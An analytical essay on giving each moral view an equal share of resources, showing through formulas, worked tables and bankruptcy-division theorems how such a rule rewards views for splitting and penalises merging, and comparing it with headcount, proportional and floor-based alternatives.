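# Counting moral views when each distinct view gets an equal share

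## Equal shares for moral views and the need to count them

The equal-share rule divides resources among people who disagree about morality by giving each moral view the same portion, however many adherents it has. With n recognised views, each receives 1/n of the total. A view here means a moral outlook or value system that could claim a share, such as utilitarianism (the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing), a religious tradition, or an ethic that puts wild nature first. The resources might be a foundation's budget, but some philosophers who write about the long-term future also discuss how people could divide up the galaxies.

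Applying the equal-shares rule requires deciding how many views there are. Philosophers use the term "individuation" for deciding whether two outlooks count as one view or two. Because each of n views gets a share of 1/n, counting two similar outlooks as two views instead of one also reduces every other view's share.

### Why people might divide resources at all

People would have little need for separate shares if they were eventually going to agree about values. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give several reasons to doubt that they will. People with very different outlooks agree today on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but this is weak evidence that they share final aims, because these things are useful for almost any goal.

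The essay also compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. A footnote models this with views that start at the same point on a plane and move at random, independently of one another. The expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time, so four times as much reflection doubles it. The model is only an illustration, since it leaves out any tendency that views might have to move towards a true moral theory.

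A better argument concerns two people who both become classical utilitarians, who think only the total of pleasure minus pain matters. They still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and which kinds of brain or other physical structure produce the most pleasure from given resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill call these questions "free parameters". They see no reason why people would settle them all the same way if there is no objective moral truth, but they are less sure if there is one. They regard broad convergence as one of the likelier scenarios, so permanent disagreement is far from certain, though still something to plan for.

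Their main hope for a world where people keep disagreeing is trade. Suppose most people hold fairly common-sense ethical views, on which a good future for ordinary people achieves most of the possible value. A smaller group holds total utilitarianism, on which more wellbeing is always better, so every extra galaxy counts. The first group takes the Milky Way and makes it a common-sense utopia, and the second takes all the other reachable galaxies. The first group has little use for a second galaxy and the second gives up only one, so both get a future very close to the best possible by their own standards.

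This division is very unequal if one counts galaxies, but Moorhouse and MacAskill do not offer it as a rule for setting shares. They claim that society could potentially reach it through some sort of trade, even if one group were much smaller than the other. They do not settle what each group should own before trading begins, though they say that the outcome of bargaining depends heavily on who has power and on what happens if the parties fail to agree. They mention an even split between two views only as a comparison, to show that the same resources can sometimes do more for both sides if they go to a "hybrid good", such as a society of people who are both blissful and wise, than if the two sides halve them and never trade.

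How much the starting shares matter depends on how far the groups' tastes differ. Suppose two groups have opposite tastes, so that each gets 90 points of value from its favourite half of the resources and 10 points from the other half. If each starts with half of everything, each has 45 + 5 = 50 points, and a complete swap, which gives each group its favourite half, raises both to 90. Now suppose the smaller group starts with only a tenth of everything, which is worth 10 points to it. The larger group has 81 + 9 = 90 points and would still have 90 after a complete swap. It therefore gains from any deal slightly better for it than the complete swap, and such a deal can raise the smaller group from 10 points to nearly 90. With tastes this different, the starting shares hardly matter. But if both groups want the same half for incompatible purposes, they have nothing to swap, and the group that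 starts with a tenth keeps only a tenth.

In a related example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Annie and Bob both care most about worship but worship different deities, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Claudia probably has more to gain from a deal with either of them than they do from a deal with each other, since nobody can worship both deities in a single act. So trade helps close rivals least, and it is also hardest to decide whether close rivals hold one view or two.

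*Stratified Utopia*, a 2025 essay, takes the Milky Way idea further and sorts the cosmos into shells, with the region near Earth for "mundane" values and distant galaxies for "exotic" ones. It lists five ways value systems might come to divide the cosmos: a market, a war, a negotiation, a single powerful system that carries out what humanity would want on reflection, and an autocrat who happens to hold both kinds of value. All five take the strength of each side as given. The essay defends a 99 to 1 split as fair because each side gets about 99% of what it could have had, but it concedes that there is something troubling about one value system taking 99% of the stars and calling this fair. The equal-share rule avoids that particular worry because it gives each view the same amount of resources and leaves its adherents to make what they can of them, by trade or otherwise.

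### Three rules for the starting shares

One obvious alternative to the equal-share rule is the headcount rule, which gives each view a share in proportion to its number of adherents. This has the same result as giving every person an equal amount and letting people who agree pool what they have.

The other competitor sets shares by credence, the probability a person assigns to a moral theory being true. This approach comes from the study of moral uncertainty, which means not knowing which moral theory is correct. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a donor, J, whose beliefs favour global health charities and future generations in the ratio 60 to 40, and defends the simple answer that she should split her donations in the same ratio. The Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* explores a version in which an imaginary agent for each theory receives resources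 in proportion to the donor's credence in it, and the agents then bargain with each other.

Dividing resources by credence works well enough for one person spending her own money, but it is much harder for a whole society, because somebody would have to say whose credences set the shares. The headcount rule requires a census of moral opinion, while the equal-share rule requires only a list of views. That is a large part of the equal-share rule's attraction, although somebody still has to decide what goes on the list.

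### What others have proposed

A brief web search, which included work from 2025 and 2026, found no worked-out proposal to give every moral view an equal share, though one may exist. It did find several related ideas, but most of their proponents either stop short of equal shares or give the shares to something other than views.

The best-known example comes from philanthropy. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy, the foundation he then led, put significant money behind each worldview it found highly plausible. A worldview, in his sense, is a set of debatable beliefs, both moral and factual, that favours a certain kind of giving. He said explicitly that the policy did not mean "divide resources evenly between worldviews".

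One of his calculations nevertheless comes close to an argument for an even split. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one of them is five times as good as each of the others, and spending ten times as much on any one of them achieves only twice as much. If a tenth of the budget achieves 1 unit of good when spent on an ordinary worldview, it achieves 5 units when spent on the best one. Putting the whole budget on the best one achieves 2 × 5 = 10 units, while spreading it evenly achieves 9 + 5 = 14. This shows that an even split can beat funding only one worldview, but not that it is the best split. If every tenfold increase in spending doubles the result, the ideal split gives the best worldview ten times as much as each of the others, or a little over half the money, and achieves about 15.7 units.

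Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, criticized giving each cause area a fixed sum every year. Fixed sums imply relative values that shift from year to year and from one area to another, so some other allocation would probably be better all round. He thought trading between worldviews could probably fix this. The same criticism would apply to equal shares for moral views if their adherents could not trade those shares.

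Other work gives shares to people or institutions rather than to moral views. *On Environmental Justice, Part II* defends dividing property rights to the natural world equally among present and future people, while allowing some departures from strict equality. In the model in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), each of a million people owns a galaxy. In *How to make the future better*, the recipients are countries, companies or individuals.

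Counting is a problem even when the shares go to people rather than to moral views. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a 2026 post, proposes that everyone should hold a share of space resources that they cannot sell. It also suggests handing out only the nearest 1,000 light-years now and letting some future competition or civic process assign each shell of space beyond that. A commenter objected that people could easily break this process by cloning themselves. The reply was that all clones of one entity could count as a single entity, which is a rule for what counts as one person.

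The discussion is young, and *Carving up the future*, another 2026 post, describes it as "extremely sparse". The post warns that powerful groups could settle such matters quickly, as Spain and Portugal did when they agreed to partition the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return. *On Owning Galaxies* questions whether human property claims of any kind would survive the arrival of advanced AI. If they did not, all three rules would be undermined.

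### Reasons for giving views equal standing

Four reasons recur, but their proponents usually offer them for giving each view *some* share. Concluding that the shares should be *equal* requires a further argument.

The first argument for equal shares is fairness to the people who hold each view. People with an unpopular view care about it as much as anyone else cares about theirs, but under majority rule they may lose every time. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a majority could ban things that a minority values highly and the majority does not especially value. Karnofsky supports the idea with a "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people make an agreement before they know how much each of them will own. He suggests they would agree that anyone who ends up vastly richer than the rest should put some resources into the causes that matter most to each of the others, up to the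 point of diminishing returns. If a tenth of the money achieves half as much as all of it, the rich person loses only half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, and everyone else gains enormously. But the agreement requires support only up to the point of diminishing returns, which may differ from cause to cause.

The second reason is that if nobody knows which view is right, nobody has grounds for favouring one. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* works out a version of this argument for cause areas. The minimax rule, which picks the option whose worst case is least bad, splits the money equally. The Bayesian rule, which maximises expected value, gives it all to one cause. A third method, dividing the money in proportion to one's best guess of each cause's value, came closer to the ideal allocation than either. Equal division therefore looks like a rule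 for people who have no usable guesses. Many investors act as if they have none, and divide their savings equally among whatever funds are on offer. They then hold more shares if the menu lists more share funds, which is not obviously a sensible way to invest.

Some people also value variety for its own sake, or as insurance against everyone making the same mistake. *Carving up the future* lists a permanent, stagnant monoculture among the outcomes that nearly everybody would want to rule out, but notes that this agreement may be less universal than it seems. Equal shares protect variety better than shares based on headcount, which would give almost nothing to a view with ten adherents in a large population.

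The last reason for equal shares is peace between rivals. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik argues that groups with different values may all do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. His example is a conflict between deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who would reduce the suffering in them even at the expense of most wildlife habitats. Each side has a 50% chance of winning outright. If victory is worth 100 to a side and defeat 0, fighting is worth 50 on average, and both should accept any settlement worth more than 50 to each of them. A side with an 80% chance of winning would want a settlement worth at least 80, so the argument from peace supports shares that match each side's strength, which are equal only when the sides are equally strong.

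### An example with three claimants

Suppose 1,000 people have 100 units of a resource to divide. Among them are 500 hedonistic utilitarians, who hold that only pleasure and the absence of pain matter. Another 400 belong to a religious tradition, and 100 hold an environmental ethic. If these are three views, the two rules give the following results.

| View | Adherents | Equal-share rule | Headcount rule | Units per 100 adherents under equal shares |
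|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic utilitarianism | 500 | 33.3 | 50 | 6.7 |
| Religious tradition | 400 | 33.3 | 40 | 8.3 |
| Environmental ethic | 100 | 33.3 | 10 | 33.3 |

Under headcount, every 100 people get 10 units, whatever they believe. Under equal shares, an environmentalist gets five times as much as a utilitarian. A supporter of the rule has to defend that ratio, and will presumably say that the share belongs to the view and that dividing it by the number of adherents misses the point. That reply relies heavily on the idea of a single view, and the religious tradition in the middle row of the table may not be one. It consists of three denominations, with 200, 150 and 50 adherents. If each denomination counts as a view, there are five views, and the tradition as a whole receives 60 units instead of 33.3. Before allocating the 100 units, someone has to decide whether the denominations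 are one view or three.

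## What a view gains by splitting and loses by merging

Any view could gain by being counted as several, as the religious tradition does in the example. The size of the gain depends only on how many views there are and how many parts the view splits into.

### The formulas

Suppose there are n recognised views and one splits into k parts, each of which is also recognised. There are now n + k − 1 views, and each receives 1/(n + k − 1) of the total. The k parts together receive k/(n + k − 1), up from 1/n before the split. Every other view falls from 1/n to 1/(n + k − 1). In the example, n = 3 and k = 3, so the tradition gets 60 of the 100 units, and the utilitarians and the environmentalists fall from 33.3 units to 20 each.

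The gain, the new total minus the old one, is (n − 1)(k − 1)/(n(n + k − 1)). This is positive whenever there are at least two views and at least two parts, so splitting always benefits a view if it has no drawbacks. Each additional part increases the gain, but by less than the one before. The tradition would get 50 units with two denominations, 60 with three, and 83.3 with ten.

When there are many views, splitting one into k views multiplies its share by almost k and barely reduces the others' shares. If one of 100 views splits into three, its combined share rises from 1% of the resources to 2.9%, while each of the other 99 falls from 1% to 0.98%. Its supporters therefore have a strong reason to press for the new views to be counted separately, and nobody else has much reason to object.

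Merging has the opposite effect. If m of the n views become one, n − m + 1 views remain, and the merged views' total share falls from m/n to 1/(n − m + 1). If the utilitarians and the environmentalists merged, their joint total would drop from 66.7 units to 50, and the religious tradition's would rise from 33.3 to 50 even though it had not changed. The merged views avoid this loss only if all n views merge, because then no other view is left to gain.

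The same arithmetic applies to any pool divided equally among names. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, study contests in which people improve on a shared problem and can enter under as many identities as they like. In one of their examples, a $600 pool is split equally among all identities that have raised the best score by at least 3 points. Carol has raised it by 4 and Alice by 10, in two steps of 5, so each gets $300. If Alice enters her two steps under separate names, three names share the pool and she gets $400, the same two thirds that the formula gives for n = 2 and k = 2. The problem also arises in cake-cutting, the mathematical study of how to divide a good that people value differently. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) notes that a player who submits several valuations under a proportional procedure gets a larger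 piece.

### The race to split

Nothing so far stops the utilitarians from copying the religious tradition. Suppose a view needs 50 adherents to be recognized and nobody can adhere to two views. The shares might then change as follows.

| Stage | Claimants (utilitarian, religious, environmental) | Utilitarian units | Religious units | Environmental units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has split | 1, 1, 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
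| Religious tradition splits into 3 | 1, 3, 1 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Utilitarians split into 10 | 10, 3, 1 | 71.4 | 21.4 | 7.1 |
| Religious tradition splits into 8 | 10, 8, 1 | 52.6 | 42.1 | 5.3 |
| Environmentalists split into 2 | 10, 8, 2 | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The order in which the views split doesn't affect the final result. A view's total share is the number of its claimants divided by the number of all claimants, which rises with every claimant it adds, whatever the others do. So each view keeps splitting until it runs out of people. The environmentalists do better by splitting too than by holding back, but they still finish with less than a third of their original share.

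The last row matches the headcount result from the previous section, because every claimant has 50 adherents and receives 5 units, or a tenth of a unit per adherent. If the minimum is *t* adherents, a view with *a* adherents can form *a*/*t* claimants, rounded down. For a view with at least ten times the minimum, rounding reduces the number of claimants by at most a tenth, so the result is close to headcount whenever the minimum is small compared with every view. If the minimum is one person, everyone can be a separate view and the result equals headcount.

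The result depends on each adherent counting once. If the same 50 people could sponsor any number of views, splitting could go on without limit, and the largest share would go to whoever registered the most views. Zanolini and Le's pool has a similar limit, because a name needs a gain of 3 points to qualify. Alice's 10 points are enough for three names if she can also divide her steps into smaller ones. She would then get $450 of the $600, close to the $429 she would get if the money were divided in proportion to gains.

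The result also depends on splitting being free. Suppose instead that each claimant costs 2 units to run, for offices, clergy or other requirements of recognition, and that there is no minimum size. A view will then stop adding claimants when the next one would bring in less than 2 units. The three views can settle at 11 claimants each, which puts them back at 33.3 units apiece. But each has spent 22 units on maintaining its claimants, which uses up 66 of the 100 units. Economists find the same kind of waste in other contests where people spend money to increase their share of a fixed prize. In practice, the costs would also differ between views. A tradition that already has three denominations, each with its own institutions, can split more cheaply than a philosophical school that has none.

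### What a minimum size costs small views

A higher minimum would slow the race to split, since it limits how many claimants a large view can form. The next table shows where the race ends in the example at various minimums.

| Minimum adherents | Claimants (utilitarian, religious, environmental) | Utilitarian units | Religious units | Environmental units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10, 8, 2 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
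| 100 | 5, 4, 1 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 150 | 3, 2, 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 200 | 2, 2, 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 250 | 2, 1, 0 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0 |
| 300 | 1, 1, 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

No minimum size gives all three views the same share. If the minimum is 100 or lower, the environmentalists qualify, but the utilitarians can split into at least five claimants. Any minimum high enough to hold the utilitarians to one claimant excludes the environmentalists. In general, with a minimum of t adherents, every view qualifies exactly once only if the smallest has at least t adherents and the largest has fewer than 2t, so the largest must be less than twice the size of the smallest. Allowing every view two or three claimants instead narrows the permitted range of sizes further. Real moral views differ in size by much more than a factor of two, so a minimum size cannot keep their shares equal when they can split freely.

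Minimums can also make shares change abruptly. With a minimum of 250, the 500 utilitarians have exactly enough people for two claimants. If one of them changes her mind, they can form only one, and their total drops from 66.7 units to 50. The religious tradition gains 16.7 units, even if she didn't join it.

How bad it is to fall below the line depends on what a view's holders want resources for. Some are easily satisfied, like the holders of the common-sense view in Forethought's example, who are content with the Milky Way. People with an environmental ethic who want a few regions left wild might be similar. They would lose little if their share fell from 33.3 units to 10, and nearly everything if it then fell to 0. People who value every unit equally would lose 70% of the value in the first fall and the remaining 30% in the second. A minimum therefore does the most harm to people who need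 the fewest resources to be satisfied.

The rest of society may lose something too. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* suggests that holders of rare values could act as "champions" for them, developing the strongest version of an unusual outlook and persuading others of any insight it contains. That would be harder without resources. The essay also gives a reason to worry less about this, since a few curious people with powerful AI could investigate every known value system, including those with no champion. Its guess is that between one in ten and one in ten thousand of those who hold power would do this. If so, a large society would probably recover most of the insights, though that would do little to make up for the environmentalists' own loss.

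### When merging pays

Views have the clearest reason to merge when there is a minimum size, because two views that are each too small to get a share lose nothing by combining. A minimum can also create odd alliances. With a minimum of 150, the environmentalists need 50 more people, which is the size of the smallest religious denomination. If that denomination stays with its tradition, the tradition gets 40 units, and the 50 members' proportional part is 5. If it joins the environmentalists, the larger denominations still qualify without it, and six claimants get 16.7 units each. The 50 members' proportional part is then a third of one share, or 5.6. So the smallest denomination does slightly better by leaving people who share its scripture and joining the environmentalists.

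Zanolini and Le found a similar incentive when they replayed the record of a real contest with $20,000 in prizes, some awarded by rank and some shared equally among those who passed a threshold. One entrant could have gained up to $4,167 by using extra identities. Two others could have gained $3,286 between them by pooling their work under one name, which would have won them second prize. The paper does not claim that anyone did either, but a scheme that mixes equal shares with ranks or thresholds can reward splitting and merging at the same time.

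A second reason to merge is that some projects need scale. In a simple model from the essay on moral diversity, each person values a unit spent on their own favourite good at 1 and a unit spent on some shared good at a smaller amount, m. If N people each put in a unit, each gets N × m, so the deal is worth making only if N is at least 1/m. In the essay's example, ten people from ten countries value "hedonium", meaning resources devoted to producing as much pleasure as possible, at 0.11. Ten units are worth 1.1 to each of them, so they fund it. According to the essay, if there were twenty people, two from each country, everyone would rather join with a compatriot to fund national glory, which they value at 0.8. This looks wrong on the essay's own figures, since each person would get 1.6 from national glory in a pair but 2.2 from hedonium if all twenty joined. However, a pair is much easier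 to organise, which may be enough to make people choose national glory.

But views can pool money without counting as one view. Suppose the three denominations have 20 units each and could fund a project that all of them value at m per unit. If they merge, they have 33.3 units, worth 33.3m to each, which beats spending 20 units apart only if m is above 0.6. If they stay separate on the list and sign a binding agreement, they can put in 60 units, worth 60m to each. That beats spending apart once m is above a third, and it beats merging whatever m is. The case for merging therefore depends on the agreement being hard to enforce. Forethought's essay on moral public goods describes the difficulty, which is that each owner does best by spending on private aims, even though all would be better off if all switched to the shared one. A merger removes that temptation by putting the money in one budget,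 but in this example the denominations lose 26.7 of the 60 units.

Merging to gain bargaining weight, as workers do when they form a union, can leave the partners with less. Suppose three equally strong parties must all agree on how to divide 100 units and get nothing if they fail. Each can expect 33.3. If two of them bargain as one, each of the two remaining parties can expect 50, so the partners get 25 apiece. Economists call this the Harsanyi paradox or the joint-bargaining paradox, and it is the merging formula with n = 3 and m = 2. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, builds on earlier writers' explanation that the partners had two "rights to talk" and now have one. He changes the procedure so that a coalition's chance of making the decisive proposal is proportional to its size. In his numerical example, two players who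 join forces go from 109/96 each to 108/96 under the old procedure, and to 112/96 under the new one.

In that example the paradox disappears because the formula takes size into account again, which amounts to counting bargainers. But weighting by size also rewards a team for adding members who contribute nothing. Suppose two players can produce 1 unit only together, so each expects a half. If one of them teams up with a third player who contributes nothing, Vidal-Puga's formula gives the team two thirds.

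Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, also conclude that a coalition loses in pure bargaining, where nothing happens unless everyone agrees, but they show that it can gain in other settings. Their example in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining* is two cable companies in separate towns, each negotiating with its local broadcaster. If the companies merge, the combined firm can expect income from one town while it negotiates in the other, so it has more to fall back on. The two owners also share the risk that a negotiation fails. Both effects let them hold out for better terms. Moral views that trade with several other views at once might benefit in the same way.

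Even then, merging need not benefit every partner. Upmann and Müller (2013), in *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions*, model two kinds of worker in one firm and find that at least one of the groups does better by refusing a joint union. *Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment* reports an experiment in which two people could negotiate with a third either separately or together. Theory predicted that they would negotiate separately, since only one of them had an interest in joining. Many joined anyway, which made no significant difference to their own payoffs but reduced the third player's.

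Under the equal-share rule, views could try to stay separate when the shares are set and then bargain as a bloc. The three denominations would collect 60 units and negotiate as one party. Unless a minimum size or a lack of trust forces them to merge, they have no reason to tell whoever keeps the list that they are allies.

### Real disagreement and new labels

Some splits reflect a difference in values. Suppose the three denominations disagree about how God wants people to use the resources, so that no single use would satisfy all three. Each then has as good a claim to a separate share as the utilitarians have, and treating the three as one would leave them with 11.1 units each while each of the other views got 33.3.

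Now suppose that the 500 utilitarians register as the Northern, Southern and Western Utilitarians but still agree about everything. As in the previous case, n and k are both 3 and the total is 60 units. The formula has no term for how much the parts disagree, so a view gains as much by splitting in name only as it does through a religious schism.

Under some rules for sharing out a failed firm's assets, creditors can also gain by splitting or merging their claims. In *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, de Frutos (1999) gives the examples of a bank that transfers part of its claim to its subsidiaries, partners in a firm who appear as separate creditors, and a husband and wife who appear as one. She proves that only division in proportion to claims is immune to both moves, so the equal-share rule must be vulnerable to at least one of them. Debts are measured in money, so when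 a bank divides a claim of 400 into two claims of 200, everyone can check that the total is unchanged. Moral conviction has no such measure, and the closest substitute is a count of adherents.

The line between real and nominal splits is also less clear than these cases suggest, because the rule itself gives people reasons to disagree. Large groups nearly always contain some difference of opinion. The utilitarians could sincerely divide over which kinds of brain or which pleasures matter most, and 26.7 units gives them a good reason to treat those differences as important. The rule also gives groups a reason to stay divided after they agree. If two of the three denominations settled their differences and merged, their joint total would fall from 40 units to 25.

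Whoever lists the moral views can mistakenly split one view into several or merge views that differ, and evidence from another field suggests that correcting one mistake can make the other worse. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, study how to pay people who supply data when some of them submit near-copies under several names. Their defence groups suppliers whose data look alike and divides the payment among groups first. If the test for likeness is too strict, one supplier's aliases pass as different people and the cheating still pays. If it is too loose, it groups honest suppliers together, which distorts their payments and lets a cheat with many names take a larger share of the group's money. In some of their experiments, a badly tuned test did more harm than no test. They could check their test against simulated suppliers whose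 true identities they knew, but nobody has an independent record of which moral views are really the same, so a test for distinct views would have to be justified some other way.

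## Division rules that leave no reward for splitting or merging

Under the equal-share rule, views gain share by splitting and usually lose share by merging, so it makes sense to look for a rule that neither rewards splitting nor penalizes merging. Economists have studied the same problem in bankruptcies. In a "claims problem", several people have claims on an estate too small to pay them all in full. A division rule uses the claims and the size of the estate to set each person's award, and the awards add up to the whole estate.

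*Remarks on solidarity in bankruptcy problems when agents merge or split* (Calleja, Llerena and Sudhölter, 2023) defines three well-known rules. Under the proportional rule, everyone receives the same fraction of their claim. Under the constrained equal awards rule, everyone receives the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed. Under the constrained equal losses rule, everyone falls short of their claim by the same amount, except that nobody's award can go below zero.

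A fourth, the Talmudic rule, comes from a bankruptcy problem in the Talmud that the game theorists Aumann and Maschler analysed. If the estate is less than half of the total claims, everyone gets the same amount, up to half of their claim. If the estate is more than half, everyone loses the same amount, up to half of their claim. The table shows the awards to four creditors who claim 100, 200, 300 and 400.

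| Rule | Awards from an estate of 400 | Awards from an estate of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 40, 80, 120, 160 | 70, 140, 210, 280 |
| Constrained equal awards | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100, 200, 200, 200 |
| Constrained equal losses | 0, 33.3, 133.3, 233.3 | 25, 125, 225, 325 |
| Talmudic | 50, 100, 125, 125 | 50, 116.7, 216.7, 316.7 |

With the smaller estate, constrained equal awards gives the same result as an equal split. De Frutos mentions an argument by Aumann and Maschler for dividing equally whenever the estate is no bigger than the smallest claim. They argue that any part of a claim that exceeds the whole estate is arguably irrelevant. This fits moral views fairly well, because total utilitarians and the members of many religions could each use everything there is, so one could say that each of them claims the whole estate.

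The Talmudic rule can reward either splitting or merging, depending on the estate. With 400 to divide, the largest creditor, who claims 400, receives 125. If she splits into two creditors who each claim 200, the common amount falls to 87.5, but she receives it twice, for a total of 175. With 700 to divide, the two smallest creditors together get 166.7 if they stay separate and 200 if they merge. Under the proportional rule, the largest creditor gets 160 of the 400 whether or not she splits, and the two smallest get 210 of the 700 whether or not they merge.

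### Why only the proportional rule is immune

To see why de Frutos's theorem about the proportional rule holds, suppose that a rule never rewards splitting or merging, whatever the claims and the estate. A group of creditors must then receive the same total whether it claims as one creditor or as several, since otherwise it would gain by splitting or merging. A creditor's award therefore cannot depend on how the others divide up their claims, because they could all merge without changing their total, and she gets whatever is left. A longer argument of the same kind shows that creditors with equal claims get equal awards.

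Suppose the estate is 400 and the creditor claims 400 of the 1,000 owed. If everyone splits their claims into claims of 100, there are ten equal claims, and each receives 40. She holds four of them, so she receives 160. Splitting doesn't change her total, so she must also receive 160 without it. The same reasoning works for any claim that is a fraction s/t of the total. If everyone splits their claims until there are t equal ones, each receives 1/t of the estate, and the claimant holds s of them.

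Some claims are not exact fractions of the total, such as a claim to √2 out of 10, which is about 0.1414 of it. De Frutos also proves that a bigger claim always gets a bigger award, so the award for this claim must lie between the awards for 0.141 and 0.142 of the total, which the previous step has already fixed. Closer and closer fractions rule out every award except the proportional one. (Her proof uses halves, quarters, eighths and so on, but the idea is the same.) O'Neill had singled out the proportional rule in 1982 using extra assumptions, including equal treatment of equal claims. De Frutos showed that immunity to splitting and merging is enough without them.

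*Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems* (Calleja and Llerena Garrés, 2022) considers a weaker requirement, that claimants gain nothing by splitting into identical claimants or by merging with identical ones. When all claims are positive rational numbers (exact fractions), this still leads to the proportional rule. Covering every possible claim takes one further condition. Either a claimant whose claim grows must not receive less, or small changes in claims must not cause jumps in the awards. The weaker requirement may be enough because everyone in the argument with ten claims of 100 splits into equal pieces.

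Claimants are identical in this sense when their claims are the same size. Two denominations with 200 members each would count as identical even if each thought the other heretical. The theorems do not represent what claimants believe, so no one can use them to tell a real schism from a new label.

A rule that prevents gains from only splitting or only merging can also harm people who do neither. Calleja and colleagues construct a rule that divides in proportion to claims as long as nobody claims more than 10, and otherwise switches to constrained equal awards. Claimants with 10, 6, 5 and 3 share an estate of 12 and get 5, 3, 2.5 and 1.5. If the middle two merge, their joint claim of 11 triggers the switch, and the awards become 4.5, 4.5 and 3. The pair loses one unit, and merging never benefits those who merge under this rule. But the claimant with 10 also loses half a unit, despite taking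 no part in the merger. This cannot happen under a rule that prevents gains from both moves, because a split or merger then leaves everyone else's award unchanged.

### Adherents as claims

One can apply the theorem to moral views by treating each view's number of adherents as its claim. If each person counts once, 400 religious people still count as 400 after they form three denominations. The proportional rule then becomes the headcount rule, and the environmentalists in the running example get 10 units whether the denominations split or merge. Any other rule based on numbers of adherents will, in some situation, give some group a reason to split or merge.

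If each view instead claims the whole resource, as the argument from Aumann and Maschler would suggest, the proportional rule rewards splitting. Three views that each claim 100 units get 33.3 units each, the same as under the equal-share rule. When the religious tradition divides into three denominations, each of them also claims all 100 units, because each would like everything to go to its own purposes. Total claims rise from 300 to 500, and the tradition's combined award rises from 33.3 to 60. The proportional rule removes the reward for splitting only when splitting leaves total claims unchanged, as it does when a bank splits and its parts share the debts it was already owed.

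This leaves a supporter of equal standing for moral views with three options. She can divide by headcount, which gives up equal standing. She can keep equal shares and accept that groups will keep splitting to gain larger shares. Or she can keep equal shares and have somebody decide which splits count, so that the Northern and Southern Utilitarians get one share between them and two denominations with incompatible aims get one each. Only the last option keeps equal standing without rewarding splits in name only, and it works only if that person has a defensible test for which splits count.

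### Stopping only the splits

A division rule may not need to remove the reward for both splitting and merging. De Frutos gives the example of income tax, where a married couple may be able to file one return but a single person cannot file as two people. When each moral view gets an equal share, splitting is the main worry, so a rule that never rewards splitting might be good enough even if it sometimes rewards merging.

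De Frutos identifies which rules never reward splitting and which never reward merging, within a large family of rules that treat equal claims equally and change smoothly with the claims and the estate. These rules are also "consistent", which means that if some claimants leave with their awards and the rest apply the same rule to what remains, nobody's award changes. Within this family, splitting never benefits claimants if and only if each additional unit of claim brings at least as much as the one before, and merging never benefits them if and only if each additional unit brings at most as much. The proportional rule meets both conditions because every unit of claim brings the same amount.

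A curve that starts at zero and bends upward gives large claimants at least as much per unit of claim as small ones. So a rule in this family that never rewards splitting cannot favour small views. Suppose each of the 1,000 people in the example claims a fifth of a unit, so that the utilitarians claim 100 units, the religious tradition 80 and the environmentalists 20. Constrained equal losses, which never rewards splitting, gives them 60, 40 and 0. Constrained equal awards favours the environmentalists, giving 40, 40 and 20, but the utilitarians can then raise their total to 53.3 by splitting in two.

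In this family, any rule that gives small views more per adherent than large ones must reward splitting in some cases. Protecting small views is much of the reason for wanting equal shares, so I doubt that supporters of equal standing could accept a rule that never rewards splitting.

### A floor for every view

A compromise would give every view a fixed floor and divide the rest by headcount. Let F be the floor, n the number of recognised views and p the fraction of all adherents who hold a given view. With 100 units to divide, that view receives F + (100 − nF)p. If F is 10 in the example, the floors take 30 units and the other 70 are divided by headcount. The utilitarians get 10 + 35 = 45 units, the religious tradition gets 10 + 28 = 38, and the environmentalists get 10 + 7 = 17.

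A view that splits into k parts collects k − 1 extra floors of size F. These come out of the pool divided by headcount, so if the view has a fraction p of the headcount, it loses p(k − 1)F from its share of that pool. Its net gain is (k − 1)F(1 − p). When the religious tradition splits into three, it gains 2 × 10 × 0.6 = 12 units and goes from 38 to 50. The utilitarians fall from 45 to 35 and the environmentalists from 17 to 15.

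Lowering the floor reduces the reward for splitting and the protection for small views by the same proportion. Compared with pure headcount, a floor of F adds F(1 − np) to what a view receives, which is 0.7F for the environmentalists. The religious tradition gains 0.6F from its first extra claimant. Cutting the floor from 10 units to 1 shrinks the environmentalists' benefit from 7 units to 0.7 and the tradition's gain from 6 units to 0.6.

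Fixed floors also have a problem that equal shares do not, because each additional part brings in as much as the one before until the floors use up everything. With a floor of 10 units, that happens at ten views, and if eight of the ten are religious denominations, the tradition has 80 units. A safer version sets aside a fixed pot, say 30 units, for equal division and divides the other 70 by headcount. The starting shares are the same, but the tradition gets only 46 units when it splits into three. It can never get more than 58, the whole pot plus its 28 units from headcount.

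If each claimant takes 2 units to run, nobody gains by splitting as long as the floor is 2 units or less. The environmentalists would then receive 11.4 units instead of the 10 they would get by headcount. The extra 1.4 units is a real benefit, but it probably isn't what anyone means by equal standing.

### Rounding and seats

Dividing by headcount has a further problem when the resource comes in pieces that can't usefully be divided, such as seats on a council that decides how to use everything else. Someone must then round the shares, and the rounding method can itself reward splitting or merging. Balinski and Young (1977) studied this for political parties in *Stability, Coalitions, and Schisms in Proportional Representation Systems*.

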